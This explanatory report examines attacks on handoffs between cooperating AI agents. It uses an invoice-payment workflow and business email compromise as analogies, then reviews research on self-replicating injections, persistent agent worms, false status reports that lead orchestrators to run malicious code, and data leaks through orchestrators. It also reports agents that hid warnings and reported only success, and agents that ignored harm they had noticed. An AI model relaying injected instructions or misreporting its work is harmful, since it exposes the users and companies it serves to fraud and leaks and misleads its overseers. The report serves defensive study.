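# Attacks on the handoffs between cooperating AI agents, and how agents could authenticate each other

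## What is a handoff between AI agents, and why can it be attacked?

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions through tools, such as reading a mailbox, changing a database record or sending a payment. Companies have begun to link agents into workflows, so that one reads incoming email, another handles purchasing and another makes payments. A handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes another agent's input. An attacker who can put text in front of one agent may get another agent to act on it, because the text reaches the second agent as an ordinary request from inside the company. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguished the danger of models reading hostile content from the flaws that agents share with other software in a January 2026 request for information on securing AI agents.

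### Agents, tools and orchestrators

A language model alone only produces text. To make an agent, a developer gives the model tools, which are programs it can call, and runs it in a loop. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The model receives a system prompt from the developer and a task from the user. It may fetch documents from a database and reason in writing about what to do next. It then writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives the values to pass to it. Software outside the model runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, the text it works from, and the loop starts again. The developer's rules, the user's request and the tool results are therefore all in the same text.

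A multi-agent workflow runs several of these loops, each with its own context, and passes results between them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a paper on securing such workflows, describes an increasingly common form in which an orchestrator divides a task and passes the parts to other agents. The coding products Claude Code, Codex and Cursor support this. According to *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation between agents, only the main agent in these products can delegate. Each sub-agent has a separate context and a short list of permitted tools, and returns its results to the main agent. Other workflows have no orchestrator and pass the work along a fixed chain of agents.

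Developers sometimes use the word "handoff" more narrowly. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Orchestration and handoffs* uses it for cases where a specialist agent takes over the conversation. When a manager agent calls a specialist but keeps control, the page calls this "agents as tools". In both cases, text from one model enters another model's context, so both are handoffs for security purposes.

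A common reason to divide work among agents is that a model's answers can get worse as its context fills with material irrelevant to the current step. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of a customer support agent that needs one fact from an order history. A separate agent can read the 2,000 or more tokens (word fragments) of history and pass back 50 to 100. Specialisation also helps, because an agent with twenty or more tools often picks the wrong one, and agents working in parallel can search more material than one agent can. However, in Anthropic's tests, multi-agent systems typically used three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. Some teams spent months building them, only to find that better prompting of one agent worked as well. Anthropic also reports that context gets lost at each handoff. For security, this loss matters more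 than the extra tokens, because a short summary easily drops its provenance, the record of where each piece of information came from and what it has passed through.

Two open standards make it easier to connect these systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic announced in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, connects AI systems to tools and data sources. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents from different makers find one another, delegate tasks and exchange results. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that A2A already runs in production in supply chains and financial services, so the two agents in a handoff may belong to different companies.

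### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows instructions from someone with no right to give them. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instructions in content, such as an email or a web page, that an agent reads while working for someone else. According to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), a typical indirect attack involves a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults but that has no authority to direct it.

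For example, a recruiter might ask a model to score CVs against a job description, and one candidate might have put hidden text in a CV telling the model to approve it. If the model complies, the candidate has steered a system without having access to it, and the recruiter has done nothing unusual. This example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Most attacks on handoffs are indirect prompt injections, because the attacker is outside the company and can only supply material for an agent to read.

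Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and a badly written site runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database can never interpret the contents as a command. Language models have no equivalent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, points out that a model processes trusted instructions and untrusted data together, as a single stream of tokens.

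Developers do label the parts of that stream with special tags that mark which text comes from the developer, the user or a tool, and they train models to use tool output as information without obeying it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering practice but denies that they create a hard security boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, offer an explanation of why the labels fail. They trained a simple classifier to recognise, from a model's internal activity, which label a passage carried. They put the same passages inside every label, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the label itself. They then ran the classifier on text that was worded like a user's request but labelled as tool output. In three of the models, it gave such text a 79% to 88%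 probability of being the user's, so the wording affected the models' internal activity more than the label did. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion of tool output with user text was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Better training might narrow the gap, but how far is disputed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past any separation that depends on the model. This is unproven, an extrapolation from a long record of broken defences, first in image recognition and then in language models. David C says only that it is "very possible" that developers will never fully eliminate prompt injection. Both conclude that companies should enforce firm limits in software outside the model.

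Teaching a model to ignore all outside content would not work either, because agents often have to act on what they read. An agent that ignored an invoice's contents could not pay it. Wang and colleagues call tasks like this context-dependent. They found that many defences do well on existing benchmarks by suppressing outside content, but fail on tasks that require it.

Researchers usually report the results of such tests as an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. If an attacker wants an agent to leak a file and 7 of 100 attempts succeed, the rate is 7%. The rate applies only to the attacks and system tested, and a low rate may only mean that the attacks were weak. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 14 used automated search to find effective wording, but tests of defences still relied mainly on templates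 written by hand.

### Three agents and an invoice

Suppose a company uses AI agents to pay its suppliers, and an invoice for 48,200 euros arrives by email. The email agent reads the message and passes the supplier's name, the invoice number, the amount and the due date to the procurement agent. The procurement agent checks that these match the supplier's record and the purchase order, then asks the payment agent to pay. After these two handoffs, the payment agent sends the money without any employee having looked at the invoice.

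Delivering a message, authorising an action and carrying it out are different powers, and an agent may hold any of them without the others. A job title lumps these powers together, so separating them helps show where the company is exposed. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distinction with a 100-dollar expense claim. One agent may deliver a signed approval without being entitled to sign one, and another may request the payment without the payment tool accepting the request. The table applies this distinction to the invoice workflow.

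| Agent | What it reads | Whose requests it accepts | What it may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email agent | Messages from suppliers and from anyone else who has the address | Accounts staff | Sort and summarise messages; pass details to the procurement agent |
| Procurement agent | The email agent's summaries; supplier records; purchase orders | The email agent; purchasing staff | Update supplier records and purchase orders; ask the payment agent to pay |
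| Payment agent | Payment requests from the procurement agent | The procurement agent | Send money from the company's bank account |

The email agent accepts messages from anyone but cannot move money, while the payment agent can empty the account but accepts messages only from inside the company. This separation is partly good design. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends separate agents for separate functions. A single agent that both read the mail and paid the bills would be far worse, since one successful injection could give an attacker direct access to the bank account.

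But the same recommendation also includes strict boundaries and controls at the handoffs, and the table contains none. The payment agent accepts whatever the procurement agent asks, the procurement agent accepts what the email agent reports, and the email agent reports what strangers have written. Although the payment agent never reads an outsider's email, the amount and invoice number it acts on both came from one. Human accounts departments divide their work similarly, and criminals exploit the division through business email compromise, in which they pose by email as a supplier or executive to redirect a payment.

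### The confused deputy

Computer security has called a program in the payment agent's position a "confused deputy" since 1988. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells what he calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language, and the staff let it write files in its own directory so that it could save them. The file with the customers' billing information was in the same directory. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing information.

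Every component had worked as its programmers intended. Hardy traces the loss to the compiler running with authority from two sources. It used its own permission to write its statistics, and it was supposed to use the user's permission to write the debugging output. The compiler could not tell the operating system which permission it was using, so the user's request went through on the compiler's permission. A confused deputy is a program induced to use its authority for someone who lacks that authority.

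Tymshare's first fix was a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it. A user who wants output in a certain file must supply a capability for it, so a user without one for the billing file can't direct output there.

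The payment agent is a deputy in Hardy's sense. The company gives it power over the bank account, and the procurement agent sends it the details of each payment in a single message. Some of those details come from the procurement agent's own records and some from the email agent. The message doesn't distinguish the company's decisions from a supplier's statements, and the payment agent applies the company's authority to all of it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe a related scenario, in which other agents come to rely on a procurement agent and implicitly trust its actions. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in that agent's workflow can then approve payments, and the audit logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

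Tymshare could have fixed its compiler, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and expects companies to reduce the risk without removing it. The basic idea of Hardy's remedy still applies if something other than the model enforces it. Each payment request would have to include the authority for that particular payment, and ordinary software would have to check it before any money moved.

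David C passes on a simpler rule from an online exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model processing a party's information should have no more privileges than that party. The email agent already satisfies this rule. For the payment agent, it depends on whether the supplier counts as a party whose information the agent is processing, and after two handoffs the agent's input no longer shows that a supplier was involved. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the resulting failure "boundary laundering", in which untrusted data crosses a handoff and the next agent reads it as a trusted instruction.

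## How does invoice fraud exploit divided organisations, and are agents alike?

Business email compromise is older than AI agents and costs its victims billions of dollars a year. In one form, invoice fraud, a criminal poses as a supplier, emails a company to say the supplier has changed banks, and waits for the next bill to fall due. The company then pays a genuine debt into the wrong account. Even careful companies fall for this, because they divide the work of each payment among several departments, and each checks only its own part.

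### A change of bank details

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing department receives an email announcing new bank details for a longtime supplier. The purchasing staff agreed the price with the supplier and know whether the last delivery arrived. But they rarely deal with bank accounts, so they forward the email to accounts payable, the department that records bills and approves them for payment.

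Accounts payable keeps the supplier master file, the company's record of each supplier's address, contacts and bank account. Its staff check that the request names an existing supplier and comes with the documents that company policy requires. A colleague in purchasing forwarded the request, so it looks as if someone who knows the supplier has already vouched for it. The accounts payable staff enter the new account number in the file. When the next invoice arrives, they compare it with the order and the delivery record, and approve it because everything matches.

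Treasury, which controls the company's bank accounts, then checks that someone with authority approved the payment, that there is enough cash, and that the account number matches the master file. The number matches because accounts payable has just changed the file, so treasury releases the money.

At every step, staff compared the payment with an internal record. Only the supplier could have told them whether it had changed banks, and nobody asked it. Purchasing left the bank details to accounts payable, accounts payable took the forwarded email as confirmation, and treasury relied on the file. The supplier may discover the fraud only when its invoice goes unpaid.

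Baltimore sent a payment to the wrong account in this way without any employee breaking a rule. Officials told The Baltimore Banner that the person who asked to change the supplier's account had submitted all the documents the city required. The receiving bank flagged the payment because the account holder's name did not match the supplier's.

### The fraud on Google and Facebook

Evaldas Rimasauskas impersonated a supplier to defraud two of the world's largest technology companies. He registered a company in Latvia with the same name as an Asian hardware manufacturer and opened bank accounts for it in Latvia and Cyprus, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison* (2019). Both victims regularly did multimillion-dollar business with the manufacturer. From about 2013 to 2015, their employees received emails that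 appeared to come from the manufacturer's staff and asked them to send money owed for legitimate goods and services to the new accounts. Together, the two companies wired more than $120 million.

CyberScoop identified the manufacturer as Quanta, a Taiwanese company that built servers for both victims, and put the losses at $99 million for Facebook and $23 million for Google. Rimasauskas quickly moved the money to other countries. To explain such large transfers, he had forged invoices, contracts and letters submitted to banks, bearing false stamps with the victims' names. Much like the companies, the banks had to judge a request by documents that the fraudster supplied.

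A federal judge sentenced him to five years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $49.7 million and pay about $26.5 million in restitution. Google and Facebook said they had recovered most of the money, according to Computing's *US court jails scammer who fleeced Facebook and Google out of $120m*.

Most cases are far smaller. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 complaints of business email compromise to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with losses of about $3.05 billion. Only investment fraud caused larger total losses that year. The average loss per complaint was about $123,000, compared with $20,699 across all the crimes in the report. In 2024, there were 21,442 complaints of business email compromise and $2.77 billion in losses.

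These figures include other forms of the fraud, such as emails that impersonate an executive or redirect the money for a house purchase, so the share due to fake suppliers is unknown. They also leave out victims who never report the fraud, and CyberScoop notes that the number of these is unknown. Only 135 of the complaints, with losses of $30.3 million, mentioned AI. In the FBI's examples, criminals used AI to write emails or clone voices, and none involved deceiving a company's own agents.

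### What each accounting control catches

Accountants have several standard controls against payment fraud, and only one of them normally reaches the supplier.

Matching an invoice to the purchase order and the delivery record catches bills for goods that nobody ordered or received, and bills for the wrong amount. It does not stop a company from paying a genuine debt into the wrong account. Google and Facebook owed the money that Rimasauskas diverted, so a perfect match between the three documents would not have shown whether the bank details were right.

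Segregation of duties, the rule that no one person may both approve and carry out a payment, stops a dishonest employee from acting alone and gives a second person the chance to notice an outsider's fraud. Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* recommends a second review for both reasons. But the second person has to check the payment against something the fraudster hasn't altered. In the manufacturer's case, treasury checked the payment against the master file and so repeated accounts payable's mistake.

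Controlling the supplier master file means restricting who can change it and verifying suppliers before adding them. Jonathan Marks, a forensic accountant interviewed by the Journal of Accountancy, also advises searching the file for suspicious entries, such as two suppliers that share a bank account. If staff pay only to the account on file, a criminal gains nothing by printing a different account number on an invoice. The weak point is then the procedure for changing an entry, which the fraudster followed in the Baltimore case that the Banner reported.

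A direct defence against this fraud is for an employee to phone a known contact at the supplier, on a number already on file, and ask whether the change of bank details is genuine. The number can't come from the email, and the employee has to place the call because an incoming call doesn't prove who the caller is, as an earlier fraud on Baltimore shows. According to CBS News, a bank had already rejected one transfer as fraudulent when the fraudster asked the city in January 2021 to switch to another account, enclosing a letter and a voided cheque in the supplier's name. Someone claiming to be the supplier's chief financial officer then phoned the finance department to discuss the change. Two days later the city paid out $376,213. The call had made the request look more credible without giving the city any better evidence of who was behind it. A call-back can also fail if the fraudster has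 already changed the phone number on file, so contact details need as much protection as account numbers.

Banks sometimes catch fraudulent payments that their customers miss. In April 2025, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to an account that the FBI had asked a bank to freeze a month earlier, after a fraud in Missouri. The receiving bank questioned the transfer, and the sending bank recalled it. Comparing names saved Baltimore's payment, but it would have done less against Rimasauskas, because his company had the same name as the real supplier.

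### Where the comparison with agents holds and fails

Agents resemble divided organisations when each one checks a message's format and sender but not where the information in it came from. In the three-agent invoice workflow, the payment agent might confirm that a request has every required field and that the procurement agent sent it. Neither check shows where the account number came from, and nor does treasury's check against the master file.

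Supplier impersonation can also succeed against agents without prompt injection. An agent that believes an email falsely announcing new bank details makes the same mistake as a clerk would, and a filter that searches for hidden instructions may find nothing wrong. With prompt injection, the attacker may also get the agent to skip a check or do something outside its task. Calling the supplier exposes the false statement, but it helps against injection only if the agent can't avoid the call. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) points out that a prompt can't guarantee this if the same model controls the payment.

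One difference is that agents act faster than people. In the 2021 Baltimore case, two days passed between the phone call and the payment, long enough for someone to have rung the supplier. Agents can take a request from inbox to bank in seconds, but the supplier still takes as long to notice that it hasn't been paid, and recovery depends on reporting quickly. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team tried to stop 3,900 transfers or groups of transfers from all kinds of fraud, and got 58% of the $1.16 billion at stake frozen. A company can restore the delay by holding payments to newly changed accounts. It can also have software compare every payment with the supplier's history, which would take clerks too long.

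Agents could track the source of an account number more easily than human staff can. When a clerk types an account number into the master file, it looks like every other entry, and anyone checking its source has to search old emails. Software that passes messages between agents can attach a source to each value, so that the account number reaches the payment agent with a record that it came from an outside email. The payment software could then refuse the number until someone had confirmed it with the supplier. This only works if the software carries the record through every handoff separately from the agents' summaries.

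### Do two agents on one model count as segregation of duties?

Companies often run all their agents on the same model, whereas two employees are different people. Whether two such agents satisfy segregation of duties depends on what the rule is for. *ContextNest* (2026), a system for controlling which documents AI agents may rely on, formalises the rule by requiring a document's approver to be a different principal, meaning a different identity in the system, from its author. The software that changes a document's status enforces this, so users can't get round it through the interface. Two agents with separate accounts could pass such a test even if they ran on the same model.

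Accountants also want a second person because a fraudster then has to fool or corrupt two people. If two agents share a model, wording that persuades the first may well persuade the second. Research on models' ordinary mistakes suggests that this is a serious weakness, and that using a second model from another company only partly removes it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer agreed on errors more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers, so a company that switches to better models may not get better cross-checking.

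Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the case closest to a payment approval, in which two models judge the same claim and both accept it although it is false. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the rate at which both accept a false claim is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

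Suppose each of two agents wrongly approves 10% of fraudulent payments. If their errors were independent, both would approve only 1% of those payments. If their errors were perfectly correlated, both would approve 10%, and the second agent would add nothing. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With those correlations, both agents in the example would approve 4.2% and 3.3% of fraudulent payments, respectively. In the researchers' tests, the benefit of mixing families was small and inconsistent. Joint acceptance of false claims fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a company would gain more by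 choosing an accurate checker than by choosing one from a different family.

Mixed pairs did somewhat better in a test of document and code review. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer. The gain may therefore have come from adding a better reviewer rather than from mixing models.

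None of these studies involved an attacker. A criminal can test wording in advance and keep whatever fools the model that both agents run on, so the correlations for honest mistakes probably understate the danger.

Two agents running on the same model can have separate permissions, but their judgements aren't independent, at least when both read the same text. Changing what the second agent reads may help more than changing its model. If an approving agent sees only the supplier's number, the amount and the account on file, an attacker can't use free text to persuade it. However, it will still approve a payment to a false account if someone has already entered that account in the file.

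### When every agent leaves the check to another

A second check also fails if nobody carries it out. Social psychologists have studied this since the 1960s as "diffusion of responsibility", in which a person who would act when alone often does nothing when others are present. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of AI agents behave the same way.

In the main experiment, a manager agent divided a programming job into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent. All nine ran on the same Claude model, and the coders could not message one another. They had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The researchers made these goals impossible to meet together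 to see which one the agents would sacrifice. They also gave the job to a single agent, and repeated each arrangement about 30 times. In a second job, agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation while attracting as many views as possible.

The table shows how far the teams fell below a single agent on safety. The sepsis score is the percentage of cases caught, and the recommender score is the percentage of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

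| Claude model | Sepsis: shortfall in percentage points | News: shortfall in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest shortfall on one job and the smallest on the other. So a company can't predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability or its results on a different task.

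To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Some coders noticed the harm but didn't try to fix it because it was outside their part of the job. Across the five models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than a team. Adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the difference to 4 points. This fits diffusion of responsibility but doesn't prove it, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them. On the recommender, the same adjustment explained only 16% of the gap, and the result was not statistically significant.

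Several obvious remedies were unreliable. Group chat helped only some models on the sepsis job. Review by a dedicated agent, another coder or the manager did not close the gap, even when reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems. The reviewers ran on the same model as the coders, so this result is directly relevant to having one agent approve another's payment.

Naming one coder as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and able to change any part of it, worked better. On the sepsis job, teams with a safety lead caught 26 percentage points more cases than ordinary teams, averaged over the models. When the manager also wrote a safety document for everyone before dividing the work, the improvement rose to 32 points. The combination was the most reliable on the recommender too, although with Opus 4.6 it closed only part of the gap. In a third set of tests, on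 writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead had a similar effect on Opus 4.1.

Srinivasan and colleagues studied lapses in checking, not attacks. All their agents were cooperative, nobody planted text for them to read, and every model came from Anthropic. The experiments support making one agent or employee responsible for asking whether a payment as a whole is genuine, which nobody at the manufacturer did. They don't show that such an agent would resist a forged request. Their safety lead could also rewrite anyone's work, and in a payment workflow that power would make it an attacker's most valuable target. A company could instead let the lead block a payment until someone has called the supplier, but not send one.

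## How do injected instructions spread between agents, and how often?

Researchers have demonstrated four ways an attacker's text can affect agents beyond the one that first reads it. The first agent may relay an instruction unchanged, restate it as its own request, or pass on a false report that causes a more powerful agent to act. The text may also make each recipient pass it on, so that it spreads like a computer virus. The table applies these patterns to the three-agent invoice workflow.

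| Pattern | What crosses the handoff | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | The attacker's instruction, unchanged | The email agent copies an instruction from an invoice into its summary, and the procurement agent follows it |
| Restatement | A request in the relaying agent's own words | The email agent asks the procurement agent to update a supplier's bank account, and leaves out that an email asked for this |
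| Escalation | A false report about the state of the work | The email agent reports that a delivery is on hold until the company pays, and the procurement agent calls the payment agent |
| Self-replication | An instruction together with a copy of itself | Each agent does its part of the attack and passes the whole text to the next |

One attack can combine several patterns, which call for different defences. Software that searches messages for suspicious instructions may catch an instruction that an agent relays, but it has much less to detect once an agent has restated the instruction.

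### Text that copies itself

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed that one document could carry an attack through a whole chain of agents. The first agent in each chain read an email, PDF or web page, and later agents planned, summarised, edited and wrote the reply. All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers tested 360 pairs of a user's request and a harmful message, such as a scam or a link to malware. An attack succeeded if the last agent gave the user the harmful message while hiding the injected text that caused it. In a separate test, stealing data required one agent to read the document, another to fetch private data and a third to write code that sent the data out.

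To measure what self-replication added, Lee and Tiwari also tested a version of the attack that passed an instruction to the next agent but did not copy itself. When every agent could see the full message history, self-replication raised the success rate for scams, malware and manipulated content by 14% on GPT-4o and by 209% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. For data theft in longer chains, it did slightly worse than the simpler version, probably because each agent had to copy a long text while also doing its own part. When agents saw only part of the history, the self-replicating attack succeeded about 20% less often, but the simpler version rarely got past two agents. The invoice workflow resembles the partial-history setup, since the payment agent sees only what the procurement agent sends.

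Attacks succeeded more often on GPT-4o than on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Lee and Tiwari concluded that a stronger model resists injection better but does more damage once an attack gets through. They based the claim of better resistance on a breakdown of why attacks failed, in which GPT-4o had ignored the self-replicating text in 66% of cases and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 9%. These appear to be shares of the failed attacks only, so they don't show that GPT-4o resisted more attacks overall. The breakdown does support the claim about damage, because GPT-3.5 Turbo often made errors or did nothing when it failed to carry out an attack. Companies can't count on such failures to protect them as models improve.

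In a simulated town of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, one compromised agent infected all the others. This took about five rounds of conversation when there were 10 agents and about eleven when there were 50. Each agent recalled only the memories it had rated most important, so the attack died out within a few rounds unless it also manipulated that rating.

Lee and Tiwari proposed a defence called LLM tagging, in which software puts the sending agent's name on each message so that the recipient can tell it from a user's request. Tagging alone cut the attacks' success rate by only 5%. When agents were also told never to modify the user's instructions, 3% of attacks succeeded. Tagging stopped every attack when combined with marking, which inserts a special symbol to separate agents' text from users' text. Marking alone had also stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded after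 the researchers adapted the attack to it. They wrote all their attacks by hand and warned that automatically generated ones might get past tagging too. A tag also names only the agent that sent a message, so it doesn't show where the content came from.

Both models are now old, and many newer agents keep files between sessions, where an attack can survive. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports 2,250 trials with five models on OpenClaw, an agent framework in real use. A single message could make an agent write the attack into a file that it reads at start-up, carry it out after a restart and pass it to other agents. According to a summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the attack succeeded from end to end in 63% of trials. When it spread through web links or add-on skills, it crossed more than four handoffs on average in tests that stopped at five.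 When it spread as text that agents repeated to one another, it degraded with each copy and crossed three handoffs on average.

Once the text was in the start-up file, no agent removed it. Blocking the harmful action didn't stop the spread, because an agent that failed to carry out the attack could still pass it on. Warnings in the agents' prompts reduced the success rate only from 65% to 37%. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports that agents in three open-source frameworks complied with stored text more often when software loaded it with the user's request than when software loaded it into the system prompt at the start of a session. A task list that an agent rereads during its work may therefore be more dangerous than the file that describes its role.

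### False reports that set off a more powerful agent

An attacker can also exploit how a system decides which agent to call next. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes the content that agents produce from their status reports, such as error messages and progress notes. An orchestrator relies on the status reports to choose its next step. If the orchestrator receives the attacker's text as a status report from one of its own agents, the attacker can influence that choice.

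The researchers tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, although CrewAI worked only with the OpenAI models. A user asked the system to look at a file or web page that the attacker controlled. The agent that read it returned a false error report, which led the system to call an agent that could run code. In most tests, the code would have given the attacker control of the user's computer. They ran each variant 10 times.

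Attacks using a malicious web page succeeded 45% to 64% of the time on average, depending on how the agents were organised. Success rates also varied widely between models. On MetaGPT, the attack succeeded 90% of the time with GPT-4o and 2% with Gemini 1.5 Flash. With GPT-4o-mini, it always succeeded on one AutoGen arrangement that called the agents in a fixed order, so the attack doesn't require an orchestrator.

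GPT-4o never complied when a user directly asked the system to run such code, yet systems built on it ran the code in 58% to 90% of the web page tests. Evidently, a model that refuses an openly harmful request can still take the same action when it looks like the next step in a user's task. Three injection templates from earlier research succeeded at most 1% of the time on the same systems. Triedman and colleagues infer that hijacked orchestration is a different threat from indirect prompt injection, but the comparison can't establish that. Their own attack also begins with instructions hidden in content an agent reads, and a template tuned to these systems might have done better than the three old ones.

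Agents could pass on false reports but leave out warnings. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but it reported only success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code. Triedman and colleagues call the agents that pass on such reports confused deputies. The authority they misuse is partly the trust that the orchestrator places in other agents' reports.

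### A leak through an orchestrator

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) gave their system access controls, which many earlier experiments lacked. An orchestrator worked with a database agent and an agent that sent email. The database had a public table and a private one containing employees' social security numbers. The database agent could open the private table only when the user had permission to see it, so an attacker without permission couldn't obtain the numbers by asking for them.

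The attacker instead planted text in the public table and waited for someone with permission to ask an ordinary question. When the database agent read the text, it fetched the private numbers along with the answer and told the orchestrator to have them emailed out. The orchestrator passed the instruction to the email agent, which sent the numbers to the attacker. The access control worked correctly throughout, because the user who asked the question was allowed to see the data.

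Naik and colleagues tested five models, running each 3,000 times. They used ten attack texts in two versions, one for an attacker who knew how the database was organised and one for an attacker who didn't. A run counted as a success only if the right data reached the right address. They report the average number of user queries per leak, and the table gives the range across three database sizes.

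| Model | Queries per leak, attacker knows the database | Queries per leak, attacker doesn't |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 1 leak in 1,500 | no leaks in 1,500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no leaks in 1,500 | no leaks in 1,500 |

Hiding the database's structure slowed the attacker without stopping the leaks. Even a low rate can matter, because an attack waits in the table for every query that retrieves it. If one query in 500 causes a leak, a company whose 100 employees each make one such query a day reaches 500 queries in five days. The chance of at least one leak by then is

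$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{500}\right)^{500}\approx 63\%.$$

An alert user might notice something wrong first, because GPT-4.1 answered only 62% to 78% of ordinary questions correctly when the planted text was present, compared with 92% to 100% in normal use.

Claude Sonnet 4 lost its perfect record when Naik and colleagues kept it as the orchestrator but ran the other agents on GPT-4.1-mini. The system then leaked once every 6 to 16 queries. The database agent had paraphrased the attacker's instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so the orchestrator never received the wording it might have recognised as an attack. Leaks were rare or absent when Sonnet 4 read the database and GPT-4.1-mini was the orchestrator. A company with one strong model and one weak one would therefore do better to use the strong one for the agent that reads outside text.

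Sonnet 4's resistance was also incomplete in another test, in which the attacker tried to get the private data copied into the public table, with no email involved. A database agent running on Sonnet 4 never copied the data when it worked alone. With a Sonnet 4 orchestrator between it and the user, the data leaked once in 78 to 500 queries. Naik and colleagues suggest that Sonnet 4's training had made it wary of suspicious email addresses in particular, but they did not test this.

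Restating a harmful request can also make a model less likely to refuse it, even when no attacker has planted anything. *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (2026) gave agents 30 harmful requests, first in plain terms and then reworded as routine work. The rewording raised compliance in all four model families tested, for example from 9% to 23% for Gemini and from 43% to 64% for GPT. Versions that came from a planning agent raised compliance for Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek but not for GPT. The direction of the change is more reliable than the exact rates, because another model judged the answers and its agreement with human reviewers, 86%, was measured on only 14 clear cases.

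### Do models obey other agents more readily than people or documents?

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models by sending them the same harmful commands by three routes. In the direct test, the attacker typed the command to an agent with command-line access. In the document test, an innocent user asked a question, and the agent found the command hidden in a document. In the peer test, one agent read the document and asked a second agent, which had command-line access, to carry out the command. An attack succeeded if the agent installed the attacker's malware.

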